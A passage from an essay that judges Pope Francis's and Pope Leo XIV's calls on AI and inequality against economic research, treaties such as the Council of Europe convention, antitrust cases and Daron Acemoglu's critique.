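More direct evidence comes from Kenya, where Tavneet Suri and William Jack (2016) studied M-PESA, a service for sending money by mobile phone. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, they compared households in areas that gained more M-PESA agents with households in areas that gained fewer, and estimated that the service had lifted 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty.

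Francis's sentence is therefore about half right as a claim about income. He also mentioned unequal political influence, which none of these studies measured. AI may repeat the pattern within countries. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) used an IMF model of Asian economies and found that highly skilled workers and older households with assets could gain most, while young people who live on their wages gain less.

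### Two field experiments

Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested AI tutoring in secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. They used a lottery to choose students for six weeks of after-school English lessons with Microsoft Copilot, held in a computer room with a teacher present. Students offered the lessons scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who were not, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 59th percentile. Girls gained more than boys, and students who started with better marks gained more than weaker ones.

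That is a large effect for such a short and cheap programme. But the other students got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from more time in school with a teacher. The programme also needed computers, electricity and an internet connection, which many Nigerian schools lack.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. Owners who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems.

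In both experiments, people who were already ahead gained more. Everyone in the Kenyan group had equal access to the same model, but it still widened the gap between them. Francis was right to ask about making AI accessible to developing countries, but these results suggest that new castes could still form even with that access.

### Can poorer countries catch up?

Optimists argue that AI could help most where expertise is scarce. A chatbot almost as good as a doctor adds little in Geneva, which has plenty of doctors, but could help a great deal where the nearest one is a day's travel away. AI tools also spread quickly. UNDP counted 1.2 billion users within three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries, although those countries have more than 80% of the world's people. Digital tools bring real-time data to about 39 million farmers in Viet Nam, and new forecasting systems in northeast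 India have doubled the accuracy of flood predictions.

Most economic models give less reason for hope. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF paper (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual et al., April 2025), estimates that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, published similar projections. If AI raises productivity strongly, output would rise over ten years by 5.4% in the United States and 2.7% in low-income countries.

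For example, if one person has an income of $80,000 and another has $1,000, by those percentages the first gains $4,320 and the second gains $27. This is the same situation as the village's Technology B, on a global scale. Francis left the village case unsettled.

The models predict that poorer countries will gain less from AI, partly because they have fewer office jobs for it to speed up. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, gives this as one of its main reasons. Optimists can fairly object that the models miss benefits outside office work. If AI provided a diagnosis in a village that never had a doctor, the benefit would barely show up in GDP.

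The pessimists have a better argument about how poor countries grow. South Korea and China got richer by exporting goods made by people who earned less than Americans. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could close this route by making cheap labour less valuable. For example, a good chatbot is a greater threat to jobs at a call centre in Manila than to jobs at a hospital in Geneva.

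Che and colleagues expect any divergence between richer and poorer countries to be temporary but possibly long-lasting, as richer economies adopt AI first. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that a technology can spread widely without helping poorer countries catch up, because access matters less than how well a country can use new knowledge.

Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) traces how inventions from steamships to the internet spread over two centuries. New technologies have reached poor countries sooner and sooner, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has grown. If AI follows the same course, nearly every country will have it within a few years, and the important difference between countries such as Singapore and Nigeria will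 be how much people use it.

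## What Francis asked for and what followed

Francis did not expect companies to close these gaps by themselves, and he addressed most of his requests to governments. His most specific request to the G7 was for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but that is about war rather than inequality. Five other requests concern who gains from AI, ranging from a treaty that governments could sign to a general appeal for better politics.

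### A binding treaty

In the peace message, Francis urged governments to "adopt a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI. He said little about the treaty's contents, except that it should encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones. His reason was the global scale of AI, which national laws can only partly cover. He also wanted debates about regulation to include the poor and the powerless, since rules written only by a technology's owners will probably favor them.

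Sceptics doubt that anyone could enforce such a treaty. A government that expects AI to decide wars or economic growth has a strong reason to cheat, and a training run is easier to hide than a missile test. But the largest models need enormous numbers of chips, and NVIDIA supplies most of them. The concentration that Francis complained about would make a treaty easier to enforce, because inspectors could start with a few suppliers. They could do much less about models people have already downloaded.

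A treaty could also make inequality between countries permanent. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries may keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise never to acquire them. A cap on the size of new AI models might similarly protect the lead of the United States and China. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. Poorer countries got extra time to comply, and richer ones later paid into a fund to help them. However, manufacturers could find substitutes for those chemicals, and nobody considered them decisive in war.

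The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest thing to what Francis wanted. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, nine months after the peace message. Negotiations had begun in 2022, so Francis can't be credited with it, although the Holy See took part in them. The first ten signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*.

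Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but a signature alone does not bind a country. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members (Eunews). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists Canada, Israel and Japan among those that have signed but not ratified it.

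Even if fully ratified, the convention would do little about inequality. Members must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but each government chooses how to deal with private companies. None of the convention's articles limits market power or funds access. No African government helped draft it, so it also falls short of Francis's request about who should have a voice.

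The United Nations has done better on that request. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, and a Global Dialogue on AI open to all member states. The panel can inform governments but not direct them, and agreements reached at the dialogue are not binding. On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal came almost three years after the peace message and asked for less than Francis had.

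### Limits on monopoly power

Francis told the Centesimus Annus foundation that protecting the most disadvantaged means creating an environment "capable of limiting the monopolizing power of a few". This is his most direct answer to the concentration of wealth and power, but he named no law, threshold or regulator. A government could cite it to justify breaking up Google, taxing NVIDIA's profits or lending to start-ups. In the same address he asked his listeners to identify suitable incentives and means of regulation, so he seems to have thought the method still needed research.

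The free-market worry that regulation protects large companies has some basis for rules that cost about the same to follow whatever a company's size. If complying with a new rule costs $2 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend a fifth of it on compliance, while OpenAI would spend a tiny share of its revenue.

Users in poorer countries could lose too. In 2023 Meta kept its Threads app out of the EU for five months because of uncertainty about EU rules, even though the EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers. A company that faced similar rules in Malawi might never launch there.

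These objections are stronger against some rules than others. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies only to very large platforms, typically those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so start-ups don't have to comply with it. Blocking a merger doesn't add to a small company's paperwork either. Francis's words about monopoly fit this kind of competition law much better than they fit a licence that every developer would need.

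In the best-known result since his speech, from a case that began in 2020, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. A year later Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He was counting on AI to weaken a monopoly, the opposite of the effect Francis feared. The US Justice Department's review of NVIDIA's plan to buy Hugging Face may be a better test of Francis's concern.

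### A public-interest platform

In his letter to the Paris summit, Francis hoped for "a platform of public interest on artificial intelligence" so that every nation could use AI to develop, fight poverty and protect its own cultures and languages. Of the five requests, this one deals most directly with the gap between richer and poorer countries. But "platform" could mean shared computers, shared data or just a website with free models, and Francis did not say who would pay for it.

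The organisers were already planning something similar. At the summit, the French government and a group of foundations and companies, including Google, launched a foundation called Current AI to support AI in the public interest. It started with $400 million in commitments and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Based on its latest quarterly profit, NVIDIA earns $400 million in about 13 hours. At $30,000 per chip, $400 million would buy roughly 13,000 chips, while the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands.

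Languages are much cheaper to support than data centres. A team that adapts an open-weight model to Chichewa needs recordings, translators and some rented computing, and $400 million could pay for many such teams. So the foundation could do useful work on the language part of Francis's request even if it had no noticeable effect on the computing part.

India hosted the next summit in the series in February 2026, the first in a developing country. More than 80 countries endorsed its closing declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign the one in Paris. The declaration promoted wider access to AI, but on a voluntary basis, which probably helps explain why so many countries endorsed it.

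India's own spending may matter more than the declaration. Its government rents AI chips to researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price and runs Bhashini, a translation service for 22 Indian languages. This is close to what Francis described, but India has a large budget and a large software industry, while Malawi would need outside funding to do the same.

Francis also wanted every people to contribute to the data that AI uses, but he didn't address who would own it. If Malawi's radio stations handed over thousands of hours of Chichewa recordings, a foreign company could train a model on them and sell the result back to Malawians. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, avoided this by building its own speech recognition system from its community's recordings and restricting how outsiders may use them. Few broadcasters have the engineers to do the same, which is a good reason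 for a public platform to employ some.

### Algor-ethics and the Rome Call

Francis wanted algor-ethics to apply at every stage, from the first research to marketing. For example, a bank's engineers would check whether a new lending model turns down good applicants from poor districts before anyone relies on it. Francis told the G7 that people of different beliefs may never settle on a single set of values, but they can find shared principles for resolving particular dilemmas.

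The Rome Call for AI Ethics has six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft and IBM signed it in February 2020 alongside the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Italian government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The networking equipment maker Cisco and leaders of several other religions joined later.

Signing is voluntary, and no inspector checks whether companies keep their word. Critics call such pledges ethics washing, meaning that a company gets good publicity from a promise that requires nothing of it. They can point out that Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

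Supporters of the Rome Call can reply that a public promise gives employees and journalists something to quote back at the company. The signatories also endorsed new regulation for risky technologies such as facial recognition. Four months later, in June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until Congress regulated it. The protests against police violence after the murder of George Floyd explain the timing much better than the Rome Call does. They were taking place all over the United States that month, and IBM's letter to Congress was about racial justice.

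Companies have kept signing voluntary pledges. On 9 November 2026 ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined six countries in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

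Algor-ethics has a more basic limitation as an answer to inequality. It can stop a model from treating poor people unfairly, which is worth doing, but it doesn't redistribute the profits from AI. NVIDIA could follow all six principles and still keep its very high profit margins.

### "Healthy politics"

Francis's last request is the hardest to assess because no leader in the room would have disagreed with it. He told the G7 that everyone should make good use of AI, but that "the onus is on politics" to make this possible. He wanted what he called a healthy politics that looks beyond immediate interests to the common good.

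In Francis's defence, presenting seven governments with a draft bill would have exceeded a pope's role, and he does assign responsibility in the speech. His position conflicts with the belief that the market or better-educated users will solve the problems AI creates. That day he also met people with a direct interest in the question, including President Ruto of Kenya and the head of the International Monetary Fund.

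Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, opened an AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome with the UN Development Programme in June 2025, mainly to support AI projects in Africa. Italian ministers had been planning it before Francis spoke. US President Donald Trump, by contrast, repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 and has pushed to loosen federal rules since.

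### What Leo XIV kept and added

Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026. This gave Francis's arguments a formal authority that his speeches lacked. Leo also wrote that AI often forces workers to adapt to the speed of machines, closely following the wording of paragraph 67 of *Antiqua et Nova*.

Leo also wrote that technology is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Francis had told the G7 much the same, but only about inventors and developers.

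Leo's call for a "disarmament of AI" went further than the weapons ban Francis had requested, because Leo also wanted to free AI from a mentality of armed competition that he saw in economic life as well as in war. But rivalry between AI companies has lowered prices, which benefits poorer users, and a truce between the companies could easily turn into a cartel. Leo's point is more persuasive when applied to governments, which may restrict chip exports or neglect safety if they see AI as a race.

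Pope Leo XIV warned the International Catholic Legislators Network on 21 August 2026 that innovation could become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism", with poorer countries depending more and more on richer ones for technology (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). Francis had used the phrase "economic colonialism" in Kinshasa in 2023 to describe foreign exploitation of Congo's wealth, and Leo applied it to AI.

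Francis worried mostly that poorer countries would be left out of AI, while Leo worries that they will get it on terms set by others. Better access doesn't solve that problem. A Malawian nurse who uses an American chatbot already has access, and she would depend on it more if its Chichewa were perfect.

"Colonialism" may be too strong a word. Colonial powers took land by force, while a health ministry can cancel a subscription or switch to an open-weight model from China. But switching is difficult once a clinic's records and staff training depend on one product, and a ministry that runs its own model still needs chips that a foreign government could withhold. Leo spoke of a risk, and his remark is reasonable as a warning about dependence.

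Leo asked the legislators for strong legal frameworks and independent oversight, so that no single ideology or interest dictates the values built into AI. *AI must serve common good, not dominate humanity, pope tells lawmakers* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) also focused on oversight. A week after making this request, Leo said that states struggle to oversee a technology concentrated in a few large companies (MercoPress, *The Pope says states struggle to control the concentration of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Francis had raised this with the Minerva Dialogues as an open question, and Leo's answer was fairly pessimistic.

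Vice President JD Vance praised the encyclical, but others in the Trump administration dismissed it, Gioino reported. Christopher Hale, a political consultant who writes a newsletter about Leo, told Gioino that the August speech mostly repeated the encyclical in a form that people would hear, since "No one reads a 200-page encyclical". Hale also thought that religious language could bring a left-wing criticism of the technology industry into the American mainstream.

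### Should the popes have gone further?

The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose research on automation and US wages supports part of Francis's case, welcomed the encyclical but thought it avoided the most important question. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, Acemoglu (2026) argued that companies are designing AI to imitate people and automate their work, when they could design it to help people do things they can't do now. It could help a nurse interpret symptoms, for instance, or an electrician find a fault. He rejected the idea that governments can let automation continue and redistribute the gains, because four decades of digital automation have concentrated gains at the top. He thought the danger was greatest in poorer countries, where a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty.

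Acemoglu was writing about Leo, but much of what he wrote applies to Francis too. Francis asked the Centesimus Annus foundation what AI is meant to do, which he called the fundamental question. But both answers he offered were about who benefits. A company could sincerely want to serve humanity and still build machines to replace workers. Francis even looked forward to some replacement, since he hoped AI would free people from drudgery. The Vatican departments came closer to Acemoglu's point when they distinguished AI that complements workers from AI that replaces them.

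*World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, Arab News' reprint of Acemoglu's essay, ends with four demands. Francis had already made most of them in vaguer terms.

| Acemoglu's demand | Francis's closest request |
|---|---|
| Antitrust action against the dominant platforms | Limits on "the monopolizing power of a few", by no stated method |
| Public investment in AI that complements workers | A public-interest platform, with no budget and no mention of jobs |
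| Regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons | Careful oversight of AI used for social control, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Rights for workers and citizens over data | A chance for every people to contribute data, with no mention of ownership |

Francis asked for more than Acemoglu did on weapons. Acemoglu is right that moral appeals on the other three issues need to become policies, although a pope might fairly answer that economists are better placed to write the policies.

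Acemoglu wrote that AI had "yet to demonstrate genuine creativity" and that imitating people would give poor results. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against the first claim, as they do against Francis's similar remark at the G7. If AI can do more human work than Acemoglu supposed, companies have more reason to automate, which strengthens his worry about jobs but weakens his argument that automation is bad engineering.

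His proposal would also be hard to put into law, because the same product can help one worker and replace another. The assistant that warned clinicians in Nairobi of their mistakes was a good example of AI that complements people. But a clinic chain could use the same software to hire fewer clinicians and pay them less, and its designers would have no say in that.
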